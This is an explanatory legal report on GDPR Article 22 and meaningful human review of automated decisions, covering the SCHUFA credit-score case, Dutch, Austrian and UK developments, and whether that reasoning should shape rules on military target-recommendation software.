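# Civilian law on human review of automated decisions as a model for military decision support

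## Article 22 and military target recommendations: the background

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people made entirely by machines, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job application or stopping a benefit. The restriction can still apply when a person signs the decision without reviewing it, as when a bank clerk signs every refusal that a scoring program produces.

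Some armed forces now use similar software, which searches data about people and places and recommends attacks. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation. Armed forces and governments generally regard an approved strike as a human decision, however little time the officer had. A hurried approval may therefore fail a legal test in a bank but pass in a command post, where far more depends on it. Lawyers and arms-control specialists disagree about whether the civilian reasoning on human review should apply to military targeting. The GDPR mostly does not bind armed forces in combat, so the disagreement is more about the regulation's reasoning than its direct legal force.

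### What Article 22 provides

Under the GDPR, a data subject is an identified or identifiable person whose data an organisation processes. A controller is the body that decides why and how to process those data and is accountable for the processing.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a data subject "the right not to be subject to" a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling counts as automated processing.

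Most of the terms in Article 22 are older than the GDPR, and *Minding the machine*, by the legal scholar Bygrave (2000), examined them in an earlier version of the rule. Bygrave described a decision as a stance towards a person that has some binding effect on whoever takes it, making them likely to act on it. Calling the result a plan or advice does not by itself exempt it from the rule. Legal effects are those that alter or determine a person's rights or duties. Significant effects are harder to define. Bygrave thought that an employer who runs psychometric tests and then hires none of the applicants could have affected them significantly, even though their situation has not changed. The European Commission seems to have thought that sending a sales brochure to a list of people selected by a computer does not affect them significantly.

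A military strike would meet Article 22's requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect on any reading, so the difficult words for the comparison with targeting are "decision" and "solely". Bygrave argued that a decision formally ascribed to a person can still count as based "solely" on automated processing if nobody actively assessed the machine's result. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be the "decision" when a lender draws strongly on it.

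Profiling has two parts, which Bygrave calls generation and application. A credit agency that works out which payment habits tend to precede a default has generated a profile, and a bank that rejects an applicant who fits that profile has applied it. Bygrave read the older rule as restricting only the application of profiles, though he expected it to influence how organisations generate them too.

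Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, a controller may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Legislation is the natural route for a state, since a tax office or police force rarely has a contract with the people it makes decisions about and can seldom count on their free consent.

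Paragraph 3 sets out the safeguards for decisions based on a contract or on consent. The controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not apply to decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain its own safeguards, so their strength depends on the legislature.

Even where an exception applies, paragraph 4 prohibits the controller from basing the decision on what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, health, and biometric data that identify a person. The prohibition is lifted only if the data subject has explicitly consented or the law provides for the use on grounds of substantial public interest, and in both cases the controller needs suitable safeguards. Military intelligence routinely uses such data, because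 a face or a political affiliation may be what links a person to an armed group.

Article 22's "right not to be subject" to something could mean that the controller must refrain from it, or only that a person may object to it. Bygrave read the older rule as letting member states choose. A state could comply by giving people an opportunity to object, and automated decisions could continue if nobody did. The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. According to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the EU's data protection authorities want the legislature to keep it that way. The difference matters a great deal for targeting because a person whom software has marked for attack will normally not know it. A right that works only on request would be useless to that person, whereas a prohibition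 binds the controller from the start.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states' first compromise draft dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026), a news report on that position, describes several changes to the GDPR but mentions none to Article 22. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees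 its own position. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced it with four new articles in its own version of the GDPR (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

### Where the rule came from

Bygrave traces rules on automated decisions to sections 2 and 3 of the French data protection law of 1978. Only a few countries had similar rules when the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the Directive required every member state to grant people a right against solely automated decisions when the processing was used to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

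The European Commission, which drafted the Directive, gave two main reasons for including the rule. It wanted people to take part in decisions that matter to them, and feared that powerful institutions would instead decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow". It also feared that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to a computer's result because it looks objective, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". This concern applies almost unchanged to an officer with a list of recommended targets. The aim of participation fits targeting poorly, because a suspected fighter has no part in the decision to attack him.

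Bygrave also noticed that Article 15 regulated a type of decision, much as administrative law does when it governs how officials decide, whereas most of data protection law regulates the processing of data. This makes the rule easier to borrow, because a rule about decisions can, at least in principle, apply in areas that data protection law does not cover.

The Directive's right to object to automated decisions had modest practical force. If a person successfully objected, the controller had to critically review the criteria behind the decision but, in Bygrave's reading, did not have to change them. A companion right may have had more effect. It entitled people to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them, and Bygrave inferred that decision-makers must therefore understand that logic and keep a record of it, including the categories of data that go into a decision and the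 part each plays.

The GDPR replaced the 1995 Directive, becoming law in 2016 and enforceable in May 2018. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe it as extending and refining the Directive's requirements, with far heavier fines, and find that it shows a clear policy preference for systems that keep a human in the loop. Article 22 no longer requires that the processing serve to evaluate personal aspects, and it spells out the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter that compares the two versions, finds the protection in Article 22 stronger on its face, though with some doubts.

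### From data to strike

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action to a person who formally decides. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives a civilian example in which an AI system assesses a customer's credit and a bank employee then decides whether the customer can borrow. The study, written for the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), calls such decisions partly automatic and contrasts them with those of a spam filter, which needs no employee.

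In targeting, the software forms part of a longer process. Procedures differ between countries, and a strike that a staff plans over weeks allows more checking than one against a target that appears suddenly, but the steps usually come in this order:

1. **Data.** Analysts gather material such as intercepted calls, phone locations, drone and satellite images, informants' reports and files on known members of an armed group.
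2. **Nomination.** An analyst or a program picks out a person or object and proposes it for attack. This proposal is a target nomination. A program may produce it by comparing each person's data with a pattern typical of known fighters, and its output may be a score or a ranked list.
3. **Review.** Staff officers check the identification and the location, consider whether the law permits the attack, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. A military lawyer often advises them.
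4. **Approval.** A commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the power, authorises the strike, postpones it or refuses it.
5. **Strike.** A crew or an operator carries out the attack, with a last check on the target if time allows, and analysts assess the result.

Armed forces can use software at any of these steps, for instance to merge data from different sensors or to estimate civilian harm. The comparison with Article 22 is mainly relevant to nomination, because that is where a program assesses a person. In Bygrave's terms, working out the pattern of a typical fighter is generating a profile, and nominating someone who fits the pattern is applying it.

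Reviewers can treat a nomination as one piece of evidence if they can see the underlying data, have time to check them, and have the standing to refuse. If they see only a name and a score, with another name waiting, they may slip into nominal sign-off, which is approval that exists in form but does not affect the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes this risk in civilian offices, where a computer's recommendation can seem infallible and staff may also follow it to reduce their own responsibility. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias. He regards many of the dangers of discrimination as similar whether or not a person formally makes the decision.

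Whatever software they use, armed forces must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not proceed if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
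- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible steps to limit civilian harm.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. With a decision-support system, a person must act on the machine's output before force is used. Both may use the same software. An image-recognition program could steer a munition onto a vehicle, or it could display the vehicle's coordinates on an officer's screen.

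Diplomats have argued for years about "meaningful human control", the proposed standard for how far people must direct the use of force, mostly in relation to autonomous weapons. A system that leaves approval to an officer falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, whatever the officer does with the recommendation, so an army can change a system's category by adding an officer. Under Article 22, adding a clerk does not change a bank's legal position unless the clerk's work is meaningful human intervention, which requires the clerk to have the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result, and to use them.

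### Four views on borrowing the civilian rule

Some argue that the civilian test should apply to targeting, so that a strike counts as the machine's decision if the officer's approval was only nominal. Others reply that the law of war already sets the test, because its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind commanders whatever tools they use. Still others want the institutions that design, buy and deploy these systems to be accountable for the results, rather than the last officer in the chain. Sceptics think human review gives false assurance, because people tend to defer to machines even when they are required to check them.

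## When a human sign-off does not count under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR does not define the word. An organisation can therefore try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the program's output. Data protection authorities and courts have had to work out how much that employee must do before the decision no longer counts as solely automated.

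### The basic test

Most analyses of when a human sign-off does not count start from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body of national data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in 2018 and endorsed the guidelines, which do not bind courts but are influential.

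The Working Party compared two ways of handling an online loan application. In the first, an employee decides whether to lend, using a profile that a program has produced. In the second, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives the result with no meaningful human assessment beforehand. Only the second falls under Article 22. The Working Party also treats a program's output as a recommendation if a person reviews it and "takes account of other factors in making the final decision".

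The Working Party said that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", for example when an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

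A call-centre worker who can read out a loan refusal but cannot reverse it lacks authority. Someone who can reverse it may still lack competence if they know too little about lending or the program to notice a mistake. A reviewer with both authority and competence who sees only the score has not considered the relevant data.

The Working Party requires the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which implies having enough time to do so, although it did not list time as a separate condition. Nobody can consider a long file in a few seconds. In targeting, where people often argue about the time spent on each nomination, this implied condition may be the most important part of the test.

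The phrase "actual influence on the result" is hard to apply. A loan officer who has followed the program in a thousand cases out of a thousand may have checked every file and agreed each time, or she may have checked none. The agreement rate alone does not show whether the program is good or the reviewer is idle, although experiments on whether reviewers catch errors give some reason for suspicion. The better reading is that the Working Party cared about how the reviewer works. On that reading, a very high agreement rate is a reason to ask what she looked at and for how long, and whether her approval was nominal depends on the answers.

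### Before the decision or after it

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person meaningfully assesses the case before the controller decides, but it remains solely automated if a program decides and a person reviews the decision only after a complaint. That later review is one of the safeguards Article 22(3) requires for such decisions. A bank that lets software refuse applicants and offers human review on request therefore still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

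In the Article 29 Working Party's mortgage example, the human involvement comes before the bank applies any decision to the borrower. In targeting, only involvement before the strike could protect the person the software has marked. A later review may help an investigation or the next person on the list.

If a controller's human review fails the test, its decision counts as solely automated. That is not necessarily unlawful, but the controller must qualify for an exception under Article 22, tell people that it takes such decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. A lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain it to the applicant, even if an agency calculated it. Meaningful review takes a decision outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, so the controller's profiling must be fair and its data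 accurate.

The Working Party accepted that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. It gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may be able to show that an automated first sift is necessary for entering into a contract. A large caseload can therefore be a reason to automate openly, with the safeguards that then apply, but it does not make a hurried human approval meaningful.

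An army that generates more nominations than its officers can check has a similar problem. Under the civilian approach, it would have to admit that the software was deciding and then justify that arrangement. It could hardly rely on a contract, so it would need a justification in the law of war, and few armed forces would want to argue for one in public.

### The Dutch guidance

The Working Party gave the test only a few sentences. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) has since tried to turn it into something organisations can use when designing a process. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the European guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. The authority also discussed the draft with its counterparts in other European countries. The draft quotes a complaint that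 the scarcity of precedents from the EU's Court of Justice and national courts does not make the task easier.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025 under four headings: human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. According to the Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. This usefully refines the Working Party's "all the relevant data". A reviewer who rereads the same figures the program used can catch a calculation error, but is unlikely to notice that an applicant missed payments because she was in hospital.

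Applied to a bank with a scoring program, the four headings lead to questions such as these:

- **Human factors:** Does the reviewer know where the program tends to go wrong? Does she have to justify herself when she departs from the score, while colleagues who follow it do not?
- **Technology and design:** Does her screen show the data behind the score? Does she see the score before she has formed a view of her own?
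- **Process:** How many files must she finish in a day, and can she ask the applicant for missing information?
- **Governance:** Who checks whether reviews ever change a result, and does that person have the power to change the process?

All of these questions could apply to a staff officer reviewing target nominations, except that the officer cannot ask the person concerned for missing information. The officer can only seek more intelligence, which takes time to gather and may come from the same sources as the nomination. Several of the questions also concern things that neither a clerk nor an officer controls, such as screen design and daily workload, so an organisation can fail the test because of choices it made long before the review began.

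PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some respondents to the Dutch consultation thought meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people cannot understand. They were referring to machine-learning systems that find complex patterns in data. Others pointed to techniques for explaining a program's output, or asked how the guidance would treat outputs other than scores, such as images and text.

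A reviewer can sometimes check a result without understanding how the program reached it. A loan officer can compare a poor score with the applicant's payslips, and an analyst can compare a nomination with drone footage or an informant's report. But the objection is right when the only evidence against someone is an obscure pattern in phone records, because the reviewer has nothing to compare it with and training will not help much. The test is therefore hardest to pass when the program has found something no human analyst would have noticed, which is one of the reasons for using such a program.

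The draft by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also refers to Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override an output. A bank could buy a system that meets this standard, and its human review could still fail under Article 22, for example if staff had only thirty seconds per case.

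### How authorities and courts have applied the test

In 2021 Portugal's data protection authority examined a university's plan to monitor remote exams with software that recorded students and scored their behaviour for signs of cheating. Teachers were to decide what to do about flagged students, but the authority concluded that the arrangement could still amount to solely automated decision-making because the teachers had no clear criteria for interpreting the scores. Without such criteria, the authority expected them to generally confirm the software's results. It could reach this view from the design of the review, without counting how often teachers disagreed with the software.

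Two Dutch courts reached opposite results in a dispute over Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Uber on the deactivations, accepting the company's account that specialist staff investigated such signals and that two employees had to agree before deactivating a driver.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 and regarded the human contribution as little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. The requirement that two people agree did not change the court's conclusion. A second signature adds nothing if neither reviewer makes a real assessment, and the same would be true of a strike approved at several levels.

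The closest civilian parallel to a state ranking people by risk may be an Austrian case. Austria's public employment service planned to use a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, to guide how much support each would receive. Austria's data protection authority prohibited it in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition later that year because an adviser, not the program, would make the final decision.

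In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside, relying on the SCHUFA judgment that the EU's Court of Justice had delivered two weeks earlier. Formally assigning the decision to an adviser, which had been enough in 2020, was no longer sufficient. The court required an examination of how far the advisers' decisions would actually depend on the program's result.

Both controllers who won at first did so because a court accepted a description of the process (specialists investigate, advisers decide). They lost when a higher court asked what those people did or would do. Three disputes are too few to establish a firm rule, and they concerned exams, work and welfare, where a delay of some days does the controller little harm. A military lawyer could fairly object that none of the judges had to consider a reviewer who could lose the chance to act, or endanger colleagues,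 by taking longer.

The SCHUFA judgment also casts doubt on the Working Party's 2017 example of an employee who decides on a loan "based on a profile". That decision was then clearly outside Article 22, but the article may now apply if the employee nearly always follows the profile.

### Who has to prove that the review was real

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller is responsible for complying with the main data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The Article 29 Working Party applied the same idea to human review, saying that the controller should record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this written study of risks for high-risk processing.

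In the Uber appeal, the court held it against Uber that the company had not explained who its reviewers were. The Court of Justice took a similar line in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. That case did not concern Article 22, so it does not settle who must prove that a decision was solely automated. A claimant will usually still have to give a court some reason to think a program was involved.

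Placing most of the burden of proof on the controller makes sense because the controller has nearly all the evidence. An applicant cannot know how long a clerk spent on her file or what was on his screen. The imbalance is greater in targeting, where the evidence is usually classified and the person affected may be dead. If a military version of the test left the burden with the victims, hardly anyone would meet it. The Working Party's modest requirement of a written record would be more practical, because a military lawyer or an investigator with the right clearance could inspect the record without publishing it.

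### The British reform

The United Kingdom wrote the test into legislation in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if it came about with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act sets no minimum standards for a reviewer's authority, information or time, but it lets the government make regulations on which kinds of cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore, in principle, declare a particular routine sufficient.

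The same Act removed the general restriction on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use special categories of data.

Nominal sign-off therefore has different legal consequences in Britain. A British lender with a token reviewer may be allowed to automate the decision anyway, but it breaks the law if it withholds the safeguards on the grounds that a person decided. The reform separates the test for human involvement from the restriction on automated decisions, and a military rule could do the same. For example, an armed force might have to classify and report a strike as machine-decided whenever the approval was nominal,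 but the strike itself would not be banned. This would not satisfy those who want the civilian rule mainly for its prohibition.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The member states' first draft dropped this change, but part of it later returned.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May 2026, appears to restore the wording of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it changes the exception for contracts. At present a controller must show that automating the decision is necessary for the contract. The Working Party considered it unnecessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist, so an applicant can argue that a clerk could have handled the case. The May text would undercut this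 argument, because a controller would not be barred from automating a decision just because a person could take it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

This would change when a controller may automate decisions, but not the test for whether a decision with a token reviewer counts as automated. That test might matter less often, since a lender that can automate openly has less reason to employ someone just to approve the output. The change would not help a state body that makes decisions without a contract, so it offers no analogy for military targeting.

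It is unclear whether the Council kept the May wording on contracts in the position it settled in October 2026. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) mentions Article 22, though a short news report could easily omit a narrow amendment to one exception.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had proposed on the GDPR and electronic privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). According to The Paypers, which relies on noyb's account, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser rules, while centre-left members have so far wanted to keep the existing ones.

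## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score is itself the decision

The test for nominal sign-off concerns the person who signs. On 7 December 2023, in its first judgment on Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) focused instead on the score the bank had received, and held that producing the score could already be the automated decision.

### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that sells businesses information about consumers. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as others in the group have.

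In July 2018 a woman whom the Court calls OQ applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a scorecard made for that lender. TeamBank read the score as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

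OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret as business information. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA in 2020, and OQ challenged that decision in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

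The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. Only a controller that takes an automated decision has to explain the logic behind it. If the bank alone took the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In October 2021 the judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

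### The Court's reasoning

The Court held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. The GDPR does not define the word, but Article 22 covers acts that seriously affect someone as well as acts that change her legal position. Under recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, a decision may also include a "measure".

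The Court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the score as automatically produced.

The Court relied mainly on the score's effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused "in almost all cases" to lend to consumers whose scores were too low. The Court concluded that such a score at the very least affects the consumer significantly. Producing a score is therefore itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays what the Court called a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

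The Court then checked this reading against the purpose of Article 22. The article lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. If only the lender's act could be a decision, the score would count as preparation and fall outside the prohibition, even though it largely settled the outcome. The Court saw a risk of circumvention because three parties were involved: the agency, the lender and the applicant. It also saw the gap in protection that the Wiesbaden judges had described.

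A score that counts as a decision is still lawful if one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The likely exception for SCHUFA was a national law authorising the decision, and the Court listed what such a law must require: sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and correct inaccurate data, data security, and protection against discrimination. The law must also give people at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. Article 22(3) does not itself guarantee these rights for decisions authorised by law, so the Court left legislatures less freedom than the wording suggests.

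### Thin review and determining scores

The Court did not assess the quality of the bank's human review or make any finding about who handled OQ's application, what that person saw, or whether they could have approved the loan. It applied "solely" to SCHUFA's production of the score and considered the bank's conduct only as evidence of the score's effects. It also left open whether the bank's refusal was itself an automated decision. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), found it curious that the Court considered the score's influence under "effects", since that influence seems to bear on whether the score is a decision at all.

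In effect, the Court attributed the decision to the body that produces the score instead of the body that acts on it. Commentary is often unclear about this. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* describes a bank employee who made the final decision, though the judgment mentions no such employee, and presents the ruling as a correction to companies that thought a final human step kept them outside Article 22.

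The opinion of the Court's advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule but does not bind them, may have encouraged the confusion. Pikamäe (2023), in *Conclusions de l'avocat général M. Priit Pikamäe*, did consider the human step. In his view a score is the decision only if it alone justifies the lender's response, so that no person who takes part can affect the causal link between score and outcome. On the facts reported from Wiesbaden, he thought the bank's part was purely formal. The Court reached the same result but did not adopt his strict causal test or call the bank's part formal.

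Under civilian law, a court can therefore find that a decision was automated in two ways. It can examine the human reviewer's work and, if the sign-off was nominal, treat the acting body's decision as solely automated. It can also examine how closely outcomes follow a score, in which case the scoring body may have to answer for a decision of its own.

The two routes can give different answers for the same process. A loan officer might read every file, telephone applicants and have the power to lend despite a low score, yet still refuse nearly everyone whose score is low. Her review may be enough to make the refusal a human decision, but the agency's score probably plays a determining role. In another case, a bank's own program might combine the agency's score with income, rent and account history, and a clerk might approve every result. The bank's refusal is then solely automated, but the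 agency's score may count for too little in the calculation to be a decision itself.

The difference matters for targeting because armed forces can fix thin review more easily than dependence on software. They can give officers more time, better screens and more training. If the officers still approve almost every nomination, the nomination may have a determining role. A commander could reply that the approvals only show how accurate the software is. That reply has some force against a charge of thin review, where a high agreement rate is only a reason to ask more questions. It has much less force against a charge of dependence, because the Wiesbaden court's finding about the rate of refusals largely settled whether the score had a determining role, and the Court did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were right.

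It is also easier, in some respects, to prove that a score determined a decision than to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that such bias can be especially influential where the law assumes that a human decides but a machine in fact directs the decision. They add that bias is hard to prove in a particular case, partly because nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been. Someone who argues that the score determined the decisions need only show that outcomes followed it.

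### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. It used "draws strongly" and "determining role" more or less interchangeably, and indicated degree only with the phrase "almost all cases". It is therefore unclear whether a score would count if a bank refused seven in ten low-scoring applicants. A low score may also be decisive when a high one is not. Pikamäe quoted the Wiesbaden court's observation that a bank may turn down someone with a good score, for example because she has no security to offer, whereas a poor score nearly always leads to refusal of a consumer's application.

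Pikamäe answered that the lender's dependence on the score is essentially a question of fact, which national courts are best placed to judge. This is reasonable up to a point, because a lender could easily evade a fixed percentage by approving just enough low-scoring applicants to stay below it.

Genicot noted that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not when another bank weighs it among several. Yet the agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would have to know in advance how each customer, including landlords, employers and insurers, will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit score as a decision, and pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

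Agencies may know more than this objection assumes. SCHUFA had a scorecard specifically for TeamBank, and it could use its contracts to ask other customers how they use its scores. Pikamäe also argued for holding the agency responsible despite the uncertainty, because many lenders may rely on the same score and generally only the agency can correct or erase the data behind it.

Another worry is that if an ordinary advice tool's output becomes a decision whenever people follow it closely, the law treats a reliable tool more strictly than a poor one that staff ignore. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* interprets the judgment as covering any case in which automated output plays a determining, though not exclusive, role. Noguera expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and employment. A hospital whose doctors nearly always act on a patient's risk score could be in SCHUFA's position.

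Article 22 still covers only outputs that concern a particular person and affect her seriously, so it doesn't cover a stock forecast or a route planner. A controller can also keep a tool that is covered if it finds an exception and provides the safeguards. But this could be hard for a public hospital, which may have no contract with the patient and no statute that authorises the score.

It is less certain that the ruling applies to tools that an organisation both runs and uses, because the Court's argument about circumvention depended on three parties being involved. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless relied on the ruling in the employment service case, where the program and the advisers belonged to the same public body.

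### What followed in Germany and Austria

The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act authorised SCHUFA's scoring. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the section regulates the use of scores, not their production. The Court said that if section 31 proved incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would breach the prohibition.

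According to WinFuture's *EuGH*, SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that its customers regularly describe the score as one factor among many. TeamBank made the same argument when the case returned to Wiesbaden, citing its checks on income and existing debts. The court rejected the argument on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the loan refusal. PPC Land reported that TeamBank requested the special score for every application and that the score influenced several stages of the process. This was enough for Article 22 to apply, regardless of what else the bank considered.

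The Wiesbaden court required Hesse's data protection authority to act against SCHUFA. It relied on the Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling on the right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. SCHUFA must tell OQ which of her data it used, rank them by influence, and explain how different data would have changed the result and why her score of 85.96% meant high risk. It need not disclose its formulas and can keep scoring people. The court permitted an appeal.

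Other German courts differed over what a claimant must show. In March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court inferred the score's determining role from its commercial use and from letters written by banks, while accepting that the score need not be the only reason for a decision (PayTechLaw, *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*). The Munich Higher Regional Court was stricter in July 2025, holding that a claimant cannot obtain an injunction against scoring without pointing to a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

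On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, set aside a Dresden court's judgments ordering SCHUFA to give four consumers the additional detail they wanted about their scores. It sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not properly established how the scores had influenced any actual contract. Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* reports that calculating a score is not enough by itself.

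The judges made the claimant's task easier. As *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* explains, she needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable contract decision at about that time. The courts then presume that the decision depended substantially on the score, unless SCHUFA rebuts this. Investigators of military strikes could use a similar presumption. If an attack closely followed software's nomination of the target, the armed force would have to show what else the officer had relied on.

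Martin Baumann, a lawyer at noyb, told the Berliner Morgenpost that the German ruling gradually weakens the right to information, because people must show they have suffered a significant disadvantage before they can enforce it. In June 2026, meanwhile, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) kept to the Court of Justice's test. It described profiling as itself an automated decision when the profile decisively guides what a third party does and so significantly affects the person.

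German legislation may make some of this argument unnecessary. According to inSüdthüringen's *Bundesgerichtshof*, from 20 November 2026 credit agencies must disclose on request every score they calculated for a person in the previous twelve months, the data they used and the most influential criteria. This is close to Genicot's American model, since consumers apparently don't have to show that anyone turned them down. SCHUFA also introduced a more transparent score in March 2026, but taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* reports that the old one will remain in use until the end of 2028.

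## The view that the civilian test should apply to targeting

Supporters of the civilian test usually argue that the reasoning behind Article 22 is a good model for rules on military software. Few people claim that the article itself binds armed forces in combat. The campaign group Privacy International notes in *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that data protection laws, such as the GDPR, often exempt defence. The group calls the result a "regulatory vacuum" and wants states to fill it with new duties.

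They therefore need to show that the reasons for requiring real human review in a bank also hold in a command post.

### Who draws the comparison

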